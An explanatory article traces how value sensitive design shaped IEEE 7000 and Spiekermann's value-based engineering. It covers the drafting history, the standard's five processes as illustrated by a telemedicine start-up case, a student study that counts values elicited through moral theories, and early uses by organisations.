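# How value sensitive design shaped IEEE 7000 and ethics-by-design standards

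## From value sensitive design to an IEEE standard, 1990s to 2021

Value sensitive design (VSD) is an approach to designing technology that examines the values of everyone a system affects, including people who never use it. Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing it in the 1990s, and the work has since been based mainly at the Value Sensitive Design Lab at the University of Washington. Its ideas now appear in engineering standards and official guidance. In September 2021 the IEEE, the world's largest professional association of engineers, published IEEE 7000, a voluntary standard that sets out processes for addressing ethical concerns while a system is being designed. European guidance for AI research has adopted the related idea of ethics by design, which means building ethical requirements into a system from the start of development.

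Tracing VSD's influence takes some care because it shares many of its ideas with other approaches. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) follow the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven in listing four claims that VSD shares with neighbouring approaches such as Values in Design and Worth-Centred Design. The claims are that technologies can embody values, that their effects reach people beyond their users, that thinking explicitly about those values matters morally, and that designers should do it early. Engineers who write a standard based on these claims could have found them in any of these approaches. Better evidence of borrowing from VSD comes from its distinctive vocabulary, citations, people who worked on both, and the drafters' own statements.

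### Investigations, stakeholders and tensions

When Friedman's group set out its approach, other researchers were already studying particular values in computing, including privacy, ownership, trust and freedom from bias. The preprint *Value Sensitive Design* argues that something broader was needed because the field had no overarching framework for handling values in design work.

The group's framework has three kinds of investigation, which designers combine and repeat throughout a project. Conceptual investigations analyse the values at stake, for example by working out what privacy means in a particular setting and how it relates to security. Empirical investigations study the people the technology will affect, using interviews, surveys or any other social science method. Technical investigations look at the technology itself, either by analysing how an existing system helps or hinders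 a value or by designing a new system.

Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2003), in *Value Sensitive Design*, used web browser cookies, the small files through which websites recognise a returning visitor, as a case study of informed consent. Being informed requires disclosure and comprehension, and consenting requires that the user act voluntarily, be competent to decide and have a real opportunity to agree or refuse. The researchers compared existing browsers with this model and used it to guide new designs. In a related study of browser security, people drew what they thought a secure connection was. One drew encryption protecting information as it crossed the network, and another drew a box around a particular place on the web. Users relied on these ideas when deciding what to type into a page, so a browser could disclose a lot of information and users could still misunderstand it.

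VSD distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with the system, from indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never do but are still affected by it. In a project on a mobile app for public transit riders, the analysis identified bus drivers as key indirect stakeholders. Designers using VSD should give reasons for leaving a group out as well as for including one.

Values also conflict, within one person as well as between groups, and the balance can shift over time. VSD has no formula for settling these value tensions, but one of its methods, value dams and flows, narrows the choices. Designers first discard any option to which even a small share of stakeholders strongly objects (the dams). Among the options left, they favour those that many stakeholders like (the flows). Designers must judge how small a share of objectors is enough to rule out an option.

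The remedy need not be technical. When a large software company was building a shared knowledge base and code repository, reputation, privacy and awareness of colleagues' work conflicted, because asking or answering a question could affect an employee's standing. The design team responded with features such as anonymous posts and with management policy on whether contributions would count in annual performance reviews.

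### Two gaps, and why VSD left them open

In 2011 the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that VSD had no explicit ethical theory behind it. Designers can learn from interviews what people value, but not what people ought to value, and inferring the second from the first commits what philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy. The lack of a theory matters most when values conflict. If a hospital system can offer faster care or stronger privacy but not both, a list of what stakeholders value gives the designer no principle for choosing. Manders-Huits concluded that judging a technology morally requires an explicit and justified starting point.

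Engineers saw a different gap, the lack of a repeatable way to turn a value such as privacy into a requirement that a programmer can implement and a tester can check. VSD's technical investigations directed them to analyse and build technology with values in mind, but did not fill this gap. In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) observed that many technology companies work by defined processes and need to know which activities to carry out and which roles to fill.

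VSD's founders deliberately left the order of work open. Hendry, Friedman and Ballard (2021), in *Value sensitive design as a formative framework*, describe VSD as formative, meaning that it guides and bounds design work without fixing the steps. They contrast this with prescriptive frameworks, which set a sequence, and give IEEE P7000, as IEEE 7000 was called in draft, as their example. On their account, VSD does contain firm commitments. For instance, designers must address the interests of both direct and indirect stakeholders, but the choice of interviews, a deck of prompt cards or some other tool depends on the situation.

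They stop there because an approach that is too specific can prescribe actions that do not fit the case at hand, and the resulting design may do more harm than good. They concede that an approach that is too open gives designers too little guidance. Openness also lets people in new fields adapt VSD and lets surprises from practice feed back into the theory, but it makes the approach rely heavily on skill. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that an expert will probably use a method differently from a novice, which is awkward for a company that wants two teams to reach comparable results.

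The defence is weaker on ethical theory. According to the survey, values sit in a delicate balance in social life, and culture and context shape how people understand benefit and harm, which is a reason not to apply one theory everywhere. VSD also distinguishes between the values a project openly supports, the designers' own values and those of the stakeholders. UrbanSim, a computer simulation for planning land use and transport, shows why this helps. Its designers leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project had committed itself to treating other values, such as economic development, even-handedly. The team scheduled regular design reviews to keep to that commitment. Such a procedure exposes the designers' bias, but it does not supply the principle that Manders-Huits wanted.

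The VSD community has largely conceded this point. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) includes the ethical basis of a value-based investigation among its open questions, along with industry uptake and how to tell whether VSD works. In 2006, Friedman's group defined a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life. The 2017 definition adds "a focus on ethics and morality", which narrows what counts as a value without naming an ethical theory.

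### Ethically Aligned Design, 2016 to 2019

The IEEE came to the subject through artificial intelligence. In April 2016 it launched a Global Initiative on the ethics of AI and autonomous systems, whose committees wrote a long guidance document, Ethically Aligned Design (EAD). They released a first version for public comment on 13 December 2016, a second in December 2017 and a First Edition in 2019.

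Two chapters of the IEEE Global Initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) are close to VSD. In one, the committee on embedding values gave designers three tasks: identify the norms and values of the community that a system will affect, implement them in the system, and evaluate whether the system's norms are compatible with the community's. The committee thought a universal set of values for all autonomous systems was unrealistic, and it recommended empirical research, using several disciplines and methods, into the norms of specific communities and tasks. It described conflicts between values as "moral overload", citing van den Hoven, a leading figure in European work on VSD, which provides a documented but slight link to the field.

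The committee's advice on such conflicts differs from VSD's. It recommended giving priority to the values that the larger stakeholder groups share, with an explicit rationale for the ranking, whereas VSD's dams allow a small group that objects strongly to remove an option altogether. The committee was not proposing simple majority rule, since it also asked for special attention to vulnerable and under-represented people, but a designer could reach different decisions from the same interviews depending on which of the two documents they followed. The aims also differ. Much of the chapter concerns machines that themselves weigh norms when they act, a project that its reading list traces to the literature on machine ethics, while VSD addresses the human designers of any technology.

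The second version of the IEEE Global Initiative's chapter on design methods, *Methodologies to Guide Ethical Research and Design*, is mostly about organisations. The committee wrote that value-based design should become the "essential focus" of organisations that build autonomous systems, with internationally recognised human rights as a primary form of human values. It recommended ethics teaching for engineers, a Chief Values Officer to support design teams, protection for employees who raise concerns, and documentation of the values that had been prominent in the engineering. It said little about procedure. The committee thought organisations differ too much for a universal model, so each company should study its own design process and find the points at which engineers can raise ethical questions.

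The First Edition of the IEEE Global Initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design* kept this approach and made some of it firmer. Its committee proposed "ethics filters" at set stages of development and a planned set of activities to involve stakeholders. The First Edition also opened with eight general principles, from human rights and well-being to the competence of operators. These chapters use the phrase "value-based" or "values-based" design, and both the second version and the First Edition list Sarah Spiekermann's textbook *Ethical IT Innovation* (2015) as further reading.

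EAD and VSD both use the word "stakeholder", but not always for the same people. In its summary of EAD's second version, the IEEE Global Initiative defined a stakeholder as anyone involved in researching, designing, manufacturing or "messaging around" these systems. VSD developed its stakeholder analysis largely to look beyond the people who make a system. EAD's chapters elsewhere use the word for users and practitioners, but they do not organise their advice around VSD's division into direct and indirect stakeholders.

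### Drafting IEEE 7000

EAD's committees had called for value-based design without supplying a process for it, which P7000 was meant to provide. The Global Initiative described P7000 as the first standards project it had inspired, and the project was already approved and under way when the first version of EAD appeared. P7000 therefore came from the same circle of people as EAD, not from the finished text.

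The intellectual starting point for IEEE 7000 was a textbook by Spiekermann, a professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business. She helped start the project, was vice-chair of the working group from 2016 to 2021 and wrote the standard's first draft. Her history of the work, *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (Technology and Society, 2022), describes the book as already drawing on VSD, risk assessment, participatory design (in which future users help to design a system) and Enid Mumford's earlier method for designing workplace systems.

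In its first months, the working group surveyed its members twice about what the standard should do, consulted industry and read the literature. It decided that the standard's processes should apply to systems of any kind, because focusing mainly on better AI or ethical algorithms would have narrowed the task considerably. Members also pointed out that engineers often lack the time and autonomy to work on requirements beyond a product's basic functions, so the standard had to address organisations as well as design technique.

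The group called its central difficulty "the two-domain problem". Innovation managers decide what a product is for and whom it should serve, while engineers turn specifications into a working system, usually through a separate process. A value that comes up in the first domain can easily be lost before it reaches the second. The group wanted to connect the two domains so that one product roadmap would contain both functional and ethical requirements. It used ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, an existing standard for system life cycles, as its initial guide to writing processes that engineers would recognise. Spiekermann completed the first draft in the summer of 2017.

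Four subgroups then refined it. They dealt with:

- the best flow of processes
- control over data where a system depends on other organisations' systems
- risk-based design, as the means of translating value principles into system requirements
- the ethical foundations

Two of the four groups worked on gaps that critics had found in VSD. The ethics group had to explain moral philosophy in words engineers could use, and its members wondered whether terms such as "personal maxims" would mean anything to engineers. The process group had to reconcile a thorough, documented search for values with agile development, in which teams build software in short cycles and change requirements as they go.

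The standard has teams use utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics to identify values, and recommends also drawing on the ethical traditions of local cultures. This answers part of the Manders-Huits criticism. Applying several theories will reveal values that an unguided interview would miss, and will give the team reasons to justify them. But the theories can conflict, and the team then still has to decide which one to follow.

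Researchers tested the 2018 draft in case studies on eliciting values with these philosophies. The working group then spent two years revising it and replied to more than a thousand comments from three ballots. The IEEE approved the seventh draft on 16 June 2021 and published it on 15 September 2021. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, later adopted it.

Seventy-seven people balloted on the standard, and 93 percent approved it. The balloters were volunteers with an interest in the subject, and 18 of them are also listed as members of the working group in the standard's front matter, which ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) reproduces. The front matter also carries the usual notice that the IEEE does not independently test or verify the soundness of the judgements in its standards. The vote is good evidence that experienced practitioners found the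 text acceptable, but it does not show whether the processes produce better systems.

### The record of VSD's influence

P7000's project description is the most useful evidence of what the drafters intended, because they wrote it before they had a result to explain. It lists value-sensitive design by name among the expected process requirements, along with computer ethics, stakeholder involvement and the management of new products. The wording is preserved by StandICT.eu, a European project that catalogues information technology standards.

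While the first draft was in preparation, John C. Havens, then chair of the working group, again named Value Sensitive Design in *Ethically Aligned Standards*, an article for the IEEE's magazine Standards University (Havens, 2017). He gave it as one example of the methods that the IEEE hoped to bring to engineers, together with value-based design and the European programme of responsible research and innovation. The article also uses the term "value dams", but with a different meaning. Friedman's group uses the term for design options that some stakeholders strongly reject, whereas Havens uses it for obstacles that keep people from realising a value important to them, and he leaves out the rule for eliminating options.

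Spiekermann, who wrote the first draft of IEEE 7000, gives the most specific account of what the standard took from VSD. She writes in Technology and Society that VSD made it seem clear that the standard would need a bottom-up exploration of values and a conceptual analysis of them, instead of a ready-made list of principles. This approach is a central feature of IEEE 7000 and sets it somewhat apart from EAD, whose First Edition begins with such a list.

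Spiekermann and Winkler acknowledge VSD more broadly. They call the VSD community the "main predecessor" of value-based engineering (VBE), the method that Spiekermann developed alongside the standard, and they quote VSD's definition of indirect stakeholders almost word for word. They claim that VBE goes further than VSD in three ways: it uses ethical theories to guide the search for values, it works out how to translate values into system requirements, and it aims to rebuild a company's whole innovation process on human values. The first two correspond to the two gaps. These are their own claims about VBE, though, and the working group was free to write something different into the standard.

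This account relies heavily on Spiekermann, who wrote the textbook, the first draft and the later history, and co-wrote the paper that names VSD as predecessor. The project description and Havens's article partly corroborate it, as does the overlap between the people involved in VSD and in the standard. Till Winkler, Spiekermann's co-author and a member of the IEEE working group, had also helped Alan Borning, one of VSD's founding figures, write the section on power in Friedman and colleagues' list of grand challenges.

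Writing from the VSD side is friendly but more distant. The 2017 survey by Friedman and colleagues places Spiekermann's textbook within the wider VSD literature, as work on embedding ethical considerations throughout software development. Four years later Hendry and colleagues presented P7000, then still in draft, as a different type of framework, prescriptive and with methods embedded in a "waterfall" model, in which each stage of development must end before the next begins. The final standard is still prescriptive, but its published abstract leaves organisations to use their own life cycle models, so the waterfall label fits it less well.

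The keywords in the front matter of ISO/IEC/IEEE's published edition include "ethically aligned design", "ethical values elicitation" and "value-based requirements", but not value sensitive design. This omission is weak evidence about the standard's origins, since keywords index a subject and the drafters were looking for terms that engineers would understand. But an engineer who finds IEEE 7000 through a catalogue will see its connection to EAD at once and won't see its older connection to value sensitive design.

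## The IEEE 7000 process, step by step

IEEE 7000 divides the work into five processes. In the first four, a team describes the system and its setting, finds and ranks the values at stake, turns those values into requirements, and designs the system to meet them. In the fifth, transparency management, the team keeps a record of the other four. The standard also defines roles for the project team, including a Value Lead, who guides the work on values and helps engineers, managers and stakeholders understand one another. In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) stress that the Value Lead is not "the person in charge of ethics", because the whole team cooperates on the design.

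They also list conditions that an organisation must meet first, such as openness to a wide group of stakeholders, commitment from senior leaders and enough time. The standard's introduction, which ISO/IEC/IEEE reproduce, describes these only as policies that make the standard easier to apply.

*A Telemedicine Case Study for the early phases of Value based Engineering* (Spiekermann, Winkler and Bednar, 2019) works through an example in the same order as an August 2019 draft of the standard. A telemedicine start-up planned to offer patients video calls with its own general practitioners, who would make a first diagnosis, write prescriptions and sick notes, and refer patients to specialists. Its selling point was a database of specialists recommended by other doctors. The company and its chief executive were real, but master's students played the stakeholders.

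The draft treated eliciting values and ranking them as separate processes, but the published standard combines them. Some steps in the case belong to VBE and not to the standard, although the two overlap heavily. *The 10 Principles of Value*, a chapter from Spiekermann's book on VBE, describes the method as "in large parts standardized" in IEEE 7000.

### Concept of operations and context

The team starts with an idea for a system, or with an existing system it wants to change. It writes a concept of operations, which broadly describes the system's parts, data flows, users and partners. It also works out where and how people will use the system. The results are a description of the context, a list of stakeholders and an assessment of how much control the company has over the systems it depends on.

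Some ethical effects appear only when many people use a service, so the researchers imagined that the start-up had succeeded. They assumed that its referrals would bring recommended specialists 30 to 40 percent of their business, and that more than a tenth of its patients would be unable to hold a conversation in German. Before asking anyone about values, they mapped the data flows and found a possible conflict. Specialists would probably expect the company to keep their ratings confidential and non-commercial, while the company might want to make money from the ratings.

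The team named 20 stakeholders. According to Spiekermann and Winkler, the direct ones included students who might want a sick note on the day of an exam, and the indirect ones included young doctors without the reputation to earn a good rating. The distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders comes from VSD. Spiekermann and Winkler also credit VSD researchers with the advice to involve critics of the system and representatives of minorities, and with creative techniques for imagining future use. Their recommendation to keep studying the context after launch follows VSD's iterative approach.

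The analysis of control comes from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, the life-cycle standard that the working group used as a guide. The start-up planned to audit its cloud host regularly and revise the contract terms, so the researchers rated its control over the host as high. Video-chat providers offered only standard contracts, which gave the start-up little control, and it was looking for software to buy outright. Patients would blame the start-up for a supplier's leak even if its own systems were secure. VBE therefore extends the ethical analysis to at least every direct supplier.

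### Eliciting and prioritising values

With the context described, the project team and a broad group of stakeholder representatives consider what the system could do to the things people value. The standard gives them three questions, each based on a moral theory. In paraphrase:

- **Utilitarianism:** If the system were in use at scale, which human, social, economic or other values would it help or harm?
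- **Virtue ethics:** If the system were in use at scale, how would it affect the character of its stakeholders in the long term?
- **Duty ethics:** Which personal maxims or priorities does the system affect that members of the project team consider important enough to preserve in society?

If the local culture has an ethical tradition that these theories do not cover, the standard encourages a fourth question based on it. The 2020 account of VBE requires this fourth question, but the telemedicine case used only three.

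Fixing the theories in advance departs from VSD, which leaves the choice open. Spiekermann and Winkler argue that many VSD practitioners therefore think only about benefits and harms, and so follow a form of utilitarianism they didn't choose. The case gives some support for asking more than one question. The utilitarian question produced the most ideas, but participants saw mainly through the virtue-ethical one that doctors who rate each other might become greedy or dishonest. Duty ethics drew more attention to equality and fairness, according to *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022).

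The start-up's business plan had listed 12 values, including efficiency, convenience and privacy. In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) describe the participants as 35 students working in 18 teams. The students found 214 negative and 253 positive value potentials, which are ways the service might harm or promote a value. Many of these concerned the same value under different names. After making the names consistent and removing repeats, the researchers had 93 unique values. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) give 54 unique value violations and 63 positive values for a Viennese telemedicine start-up, but they do not explain how these figures relate to those above.

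VBE and the standard sort the material using a three-layer account of values derived from the German philosopher Max Scheler. Scheler held that values exist independently of anyone's opinion and that people become aware of them through feeling. On this view, privacy is just as valuable even if a chief executive thinks it is outdated.

The top layer is the core value, which is central to a particular system in its context. Below it are value qualities, which the standard calls value demonstrators, the concrete ways in which the core value is shown or undermined. The lowest layer is value dispositions, the features of the system that enable or inhibit a value. In the telemedicine case, equality was a core value, and the inclusion of uninsured patients was one of its qualities. One possible disposition was a doctor's screen that omits the patient's insurance status. Engineers can build only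 the disposition, so whether uninsured patients receive equal care still depends on the doctors.

The Value Lead, called the "value expert" in the 2020 account, is mainly responsible for sorting the values. In the telemedicine case, this took several days and produced 14 clusters, each built around a core value such as trust, privacy, honesty or knowledge. The researchers chose the core values largely by how often participants had mentioned them. They warn that a value few people mention can be more essential, so the expert should make the final judgement and confirm it with stakeholders. This gives one person a lot of influence over what the company considers next.

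Until this point no value counts for more than another, because the process keeps naming values separate from ranking them, as IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021) explained. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the clusters. The standard has seven criteria for a good ranking, which Spiekermann and Winkler quote. In paraphrase:

1. Stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and avoids needless harm.
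2. The organisation does not treat people merely as a means to an end.
3. Its leaders can take responsibility for the ranking under their own personal maxims.
4. The ranking respects any ethical principles the organisation has already declared.
5. The organisation can commit to the ranking in its business mission.
6. The system preserves the environment as far as possible.
7. The organisation has considered existing ethical guidelines.

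VSD usually resolves tensions between values by balancing them, without dropping any. VBE ranks them, because Scheler thought that values form a natural hierarchy in which higher values last longer, satisfy people more deeply and depend less on other values. Respect between doctors ranks above efficiency, for example, since it makes sense to ask what efficiency is good for. It is less clear how much of this hierarchy is in the standard. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine reported that P7000 quoted criteria for telling higher values from lower ones, but the seven criteria above contain no such test.

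In the telemedicine case, the researchers spread the 14 clusters on a table and discussed them with the chief executive. They advised him to put knowledge first. The platform would then have helped doctors support one another with difficult diagnoses, which might have improved care in rural areas and won the medical profession's backing. It would also have needed very strong security, because it would have stored patient data and shared it between doctors.

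He put equality first because he wanted everyone to have access to a good specialist. The service became a lean help desk that would store as little patient data as possible and pass people on quickly. This design reduced some of the cost of protecting privacy, but the service now depended on honest recommendations and on specialists who would treat poorer patients at affordable prices. Trust came second until a check against data protection law moved privacy above it.

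Either ranking could plausibly meet the seven criteria, which are more useful for ruling out bad rankings than for choosing between two good ones. Scheler's hierarchy did not determine the choice either. The chief executive placed empathy and fairness near the bottom, alongside efficiency, although empathy and fairness seem at least as worthwhile in themselves as respect. The case report also describes only him and the researchers doing the ranking, whereas the first criterion in the final standard requires stakeholders to agree.

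### Defining ethical requirements

The third process starts from the ranked clusters, which contain only what stakeholders thought to mention. The Value Lead and the team therefore begin by consulting the law and the philosophical literature to complete each cluster. In the telemedicine case, participants had described privacy in terms of security, anonymity and control over health data, and European data protection law added qualities such as data portability. VBE takes this conceptual investigation from VSD but puts it after stakeholder input, whereas VSD leaves the order of its investigations open.

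The team then writes ethical value requirements (EVRs) for each value quality. An EVR can be technical or organisational. None of the five that Spiekermann and Winkler give for equality was technical, and the start-up's management could have acted on them without new software. If two EVRs conflict, the team has to rank them or reconsider its ranking of the values, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. In the telemedicine case, the researchers first dropped any value quality that the company could not influence. This kept the list practical but left some participants' concerns without a requirement.

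For example, one value quality of privacy is informed consent. Spiekermann and Winkler turn this into an EVR requiring that users can consent easily and in an informed way, where "informed" means that laypeople can find the information instantly and understand it. Because people could still disagree about whether a consent screen meets this requirement, Spiekermann and Winkler recommend adding a threshold where possible. A hypothetical threshold for the start-up is that, in a test with 50 prospective patients, including some who speak little German, at least 45 can explain who will see their video recording and how to refuse.

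The 2020 paper lists four consent requirements for the start-up: a clear description of how it uses data, voluntary agreement, an easy way to decline, and safeguards against people consenting to something they do not understand. These match four of the five conditions in the browser cookie study by Friedman's group, all but competence to decide. Spiekermann and Winkler do not cite the study at this point, so the match may reflect a shared understanding of consent.

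### Risk-based design

For each EVR, engineers ask what could prevent the system from meeting it. They call each possible cause a threat and each measure against it a control. The controls become system requirements, which the team combines with the ordinary functional requirements in a single design.

A hypothetical threat to the consent requirement is that a patient in pain agrees without reading, just to reach the doctor. A hypothetical control would be to show a short summary in several languages when the patient books, and to let the call go ahead unrecorded if the patient refuses. The team has to work out such solutions itself. According to the scope statement reproduced in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy.

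VBE offers three routes from an EVR to a design:

- Managers deal directly with requirements that need only organisational action.
- Most technical requirements go through a light risk analysis that fits agile development.
- Requirements whose failure could seriously harm people or break an important law get a full risk assessment. The team asks how much damage a failure would do, decides which threats are realistic, chooses controls of matching strength and records the risk that remains.

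Spiekermann and Winkler equate the light analysis with the standard's own process and note that other standards already cover full impact assessments. The start-up handled health data, so its privacy requirements needed the full assessment. The case study ends with a recommendation to carry one out, so it does not test this part of the method.

The risk logic comes from security engineering, not from VSD. Methods for assessing risks to security, privacy and safety were well established, but according to Spiekermann and Winkler, nobody had yet extended them to values in general. Engineers can sometimes calculate the probability of a security failure, but rarely that of a loss of trust between doctors, so VBE lets them judge whether such a threat is realistic instead.

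VSD's influence is clearer in the lighter route. Designers often use personas, fictional people who stand in for typical users. VBE adds personas for indirect stakeholders. The start-up would have needed one for the doctors who recommend specialists, to work out, for example, whether they would want to stay anonymous. Teams also test prototypes and return to the earlier steps if new values emerge.

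### Transparency management

While the other processes are under way, the team records their results in the Value Register. Each entry has a number, so that an auditor can trace a control back to the value it protects. The entry for the consent example might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2.1.1 | Invented |
| Core value | Privacy | Telemedicine case |
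| Value quality | Informed consent | Spiekermann and Winkler |
| EVR | Users can consent easily, with information that laypeople can find instantly and understand | Spiekermann and Winkler |
| Threshold | 45 of 50 test patients can explain who will see the recording and how to refuse | Invented |
| Threat | A patient in pain agrees without reading | Invented |
| Control | Short summary at booking, in several languages; the call goes ahead unrecorded after a refusal | Invented |
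| Signed by | An executive for the value's priority, an engineer for the level of control | VBE |

In VBE, the team also records which stakeholders took part and where they disagreed. Executives publish a short statement of the values they have prioritized. The researchers' draft for the start-up promised any patient access to the right specialists, and also committed the company to privacy, trust, honesty and accuracy.

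Spiekermann and Winkler expect people to take more care over a decision that carries their name, and they suggest that a team should reconsider a decision nobody is willing to sign. They concede that the paperwork takes time, which is unpopular in agile development.

This traceable route from a value to a control is one of the main differences between VBE and VSD. Spiekermann and Winkler call the register objective proof of the engineers' intent, but they accept that it is hard to show at the end of a project that a system has achieved its values. A complete entry for informed consent would show that the team took the problem seriously, but the team would still have to test against the threshold to find out whether patients understood what they had agreed to.

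### Starting too late

The start-up's chief executive received the results a year into his project. He did not want to hear that competition and distrust among doctors could undermine his business. He spent another year in talks with doctors' associations. After they declined to cooperate, he gave up the idea of ranking doctors. The students had identified doctors' support as a condition for success, but the published accounts do not give the associations' reasons for refusing.

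Spiekermann and Winkler concluded that VBE seemed advisable only early on, while a company's mission is still open, or in an ethical crisis serious enough to make the company accept radical change. By 2022, they thought companies could also apply VBE to existing systems if they were prepared to invest heavily. The investment is needed because the analysis typically leads to a very different idea of the product and often requires changes to its architecture.

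## Trials of IEEE 7000 and objections to it, 2018 to 2026

Bednar and Spiekermann used the telemedicine service and two other products to study whether questions based on ethical theories help people notice things that ordinary product planning misses. The study covers the search for values, only an early part of IEEE 7000. Evidence about the later steps, and about organisations that have adopted the standard, comes mostly from short accounts by people involved in the work.

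### Counting values

The participants were 71 master's students in information systems, trained in both computing and business. Twelve worked on an app that organises bicycle couriers for restaurant deliveries, 24 worked on a fictitious smart teddy bear for young children, and the other 35 worked in teams on the telemedicine service.

After about six hours of lectures on innovation planning, all the students drew up a product roadmap, a plan of the features that a company intends to add over time. They considered new technology, competitors and the presumed needs of users. Several weeks later, after six hours of teaching on ethics, they analysed the same product again, using utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics in turn. They named the value behind each benefit, harm, virtue or maxim and suggested how the design could take account of it.

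Two coders then sorted more than 2,000 ideas. The researchers counted an idea only the first time a participant or team had it, so a student who wrote "privacy" in the roadmap got no credit for repeating it in the ethics task. A "value idea" was any idea that named or implied a value. For example, encryption counted as security. These are the averages per participant, or per team for telemedicine:

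| What the researchers counted | Roadmap | New in the ethics task |
|---|---|---|
| Value ideas, courier app | 3.9 | 19.4 |
| Value ideas, teddy bear | 4.4 | 16.1 |
| Value ideas, telemedicine | 7.7 | 18.9 |
| Value ideas, all products | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Possible harms, all products | 0 | 10.0 |
| Stakeholder groups, all products | 2.3 | 4.9 |

Technical values such as ease of use made up 62 percent of the value ideas in the roadmaps but only 5 percent in the ethics task, where individual values such as free time and control were the most common. Of the 47 virtues the researchers identified across the three products, 44 came from answers to the virtue-ethics question.

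Only about 1 percent of the students' value ideas in the ethics task concerned the environment. Bednar and Spiekermann could not tell whether their instructions or their choice of theories caused this. The standard calls for organisations to preserve the environment when they rank values, but a team may have no environmental value on its list by then.

Spiekermann and Winkler had already made two stronger claims about this research, citing a 2021 working paper. They wrote that each stakeholder in three case studies had identified an average of 16 to 19 values, and that VBE detected ten times as many harms as ordinary development. The first figure matches the averages in the published study, so the "stakeholders" were students or teams of students. The second has no clear basis in the published results. The roadmaps contained no harms, so no ratio can be calculated, and the claim may reflect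 the average of ten harms in the ethics task.

The roadmap's score of zero is also less surprising given the students' instructions. They had to look for harms in the ethics task, but at technology, competitors and users' needs in the roadmap task. The result is still useful because many companies plan products with roadmaps and could be overlooking harms in the same way. But it doesn't show that a team needs moral philosophy to find them. A third group, asked only to list everything that could go wrong and for whom, might have found many of the same problems.

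The comparison also left out VSD. Bednar and Spiekermann chose roadmapping as the baseline because it is still common in industry, which is reasonable if the aim is to persuade companies to change. The study therefore does not show whether designers find more with VBE's fixed set of theories than with VSD's own methods, which also direct them to indirect stakeholders and long-term effects.

Since the roadmap always came first, the students had received more teaching and knew the product better by the time they reached the ethics task. Excluding repeated ideas from the count does not remove this effect of practice. The researchers acknowledge this problem and the limits of a student sample, and they advise caution in reading their statistical tests. However, the number of questions cannot explain the whole difference, because the utilitarian question alone produced an average of 9.3 new value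 ideas, compared with 5.4 for the entire roadmap.

A team that lists 18 values is less likely to have overlooked an important one than a team that lists five. But counting values gives a serious invasion of a child's privacy the same weight as a minor inconvenience, and it does not show that a predicted harm would occur. The researchers also scored an idea's originality by how few other participants had it, but a rare idea can be useless. They did not build the products, so the study cannot show whether longer lists lead to better designs.

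### Use by organisations

Spiekermann interviewed the chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform that offers young people training and work opportunities, after a VBE case study in 2021. He estimated an "80–85% change" in the way a team designs a system, which is the best-known figure from practice, and said that he would "definitely use it again". He particularly liked VBE's attention to value for stakeholders instead of what he called the usual "founder-mentality".

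His percentage is an impression of how different the design process would be, not a measure of changes to Yoma itself. Spiekermann and Winkler cite Yoma and the telemedicine case as evidence that VBE typically changes the product too, but they do not describe what changed in Yoma. The interview is better evidence that an experienced manager found the method worthwhile than that it changed the product, although he was speaking to the person who had developed the method.

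Later uses have mostly been in Austria. The City of Vienna announced in October 2024 that it would use VBE to improve Mein Wien, its online platform for residents, according to the Wikipedia article *Value-based engineering*. The article also lists a training provider that used VBE to assess the introduction of an ERP system, which is software for managing company functions such as finance and staffing. The article describes the purpose of both projects but does not mention any resulting change to either design.

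The training provider was ibis acam, and accounts of its project differ. Wikipedia describes VBE as an evaluation method for the ERP rollout, but it cites an article from the consultancy Plaut whose title calls the work a first software development project with VBE. The Meetup programme for a June 2024 event at Spiekermann's university lists a talk by Plaut on "Value-based Engineering for AI at ibis acam". Evaluating software that a company has already chosen is a much weaker test of the method than using it in a project where the team can still change the design.

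FEASTS, a project on cultured meat and seafood, used VBE in a May 2025 ethical impact assessment of the field. This suggests the method's questions about values can be useful outside computing. But assessing a whole field of food technology does not require a team to turn values into system requirements, so the assessment left the engineering steps largely untested.

The staff of datahub.tirol, a service through which public bodies and businesses in the Austrian region of Tyrol share data, reported going further into those steps. They told the IEEE that they had worked with people from government, municipalities and tourism to agree on values such as sovereignty, fairness and transparency, and had then translated these directly into system requirements. VSD had left this part of the process open, and the project suggests that organisations can carry it out. Showing that the requirements made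 the service fairer would take separate evidence from the people whose data it handles.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. Spiekermann, who worked on the standard and VBE, also co-wrote the student study and interviewed the Yoma manager. Organisations are also more likely to publicise projects that went well. However, Bednar and Spiekermann published the student study's coding categories and reported how often their coders agreed, so other researchers could repeat the study. The best way to answer the objection would be for an independent group to do so.

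Work by other authors has begun to appear. Bohr, Pautasso and Zimmermann (2025) published an article in IEEE Software in which practitioners reflect on the standard's origins and early adoption. The article is not fully independent of the standard, since Bohr appears to be the Barbara Bohr whom ISO/IEC/IEEE list as a member of the working group. Interviews of this kind can reveal where a process is difficult to follow, but they can't show how the same projects would have turned out without it.

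### Scheler's ethics and the standard

VBE's philosophical foundation includes the claim that some values are really higher than others, a question that VSD's 2006 definition of a value leaves open. The claim relies on Scheler's controversial view that values exist independently of anyone's opinion. Many philosophers think that values depend on what people care about or on a society's practices. If they are right, a Value Lead who ranks respect above efficiency is making a choice rather than discovering a fact. Even people who agree with Scheler need some way to tell whose feelings about values are accurate when those feelings conflict.

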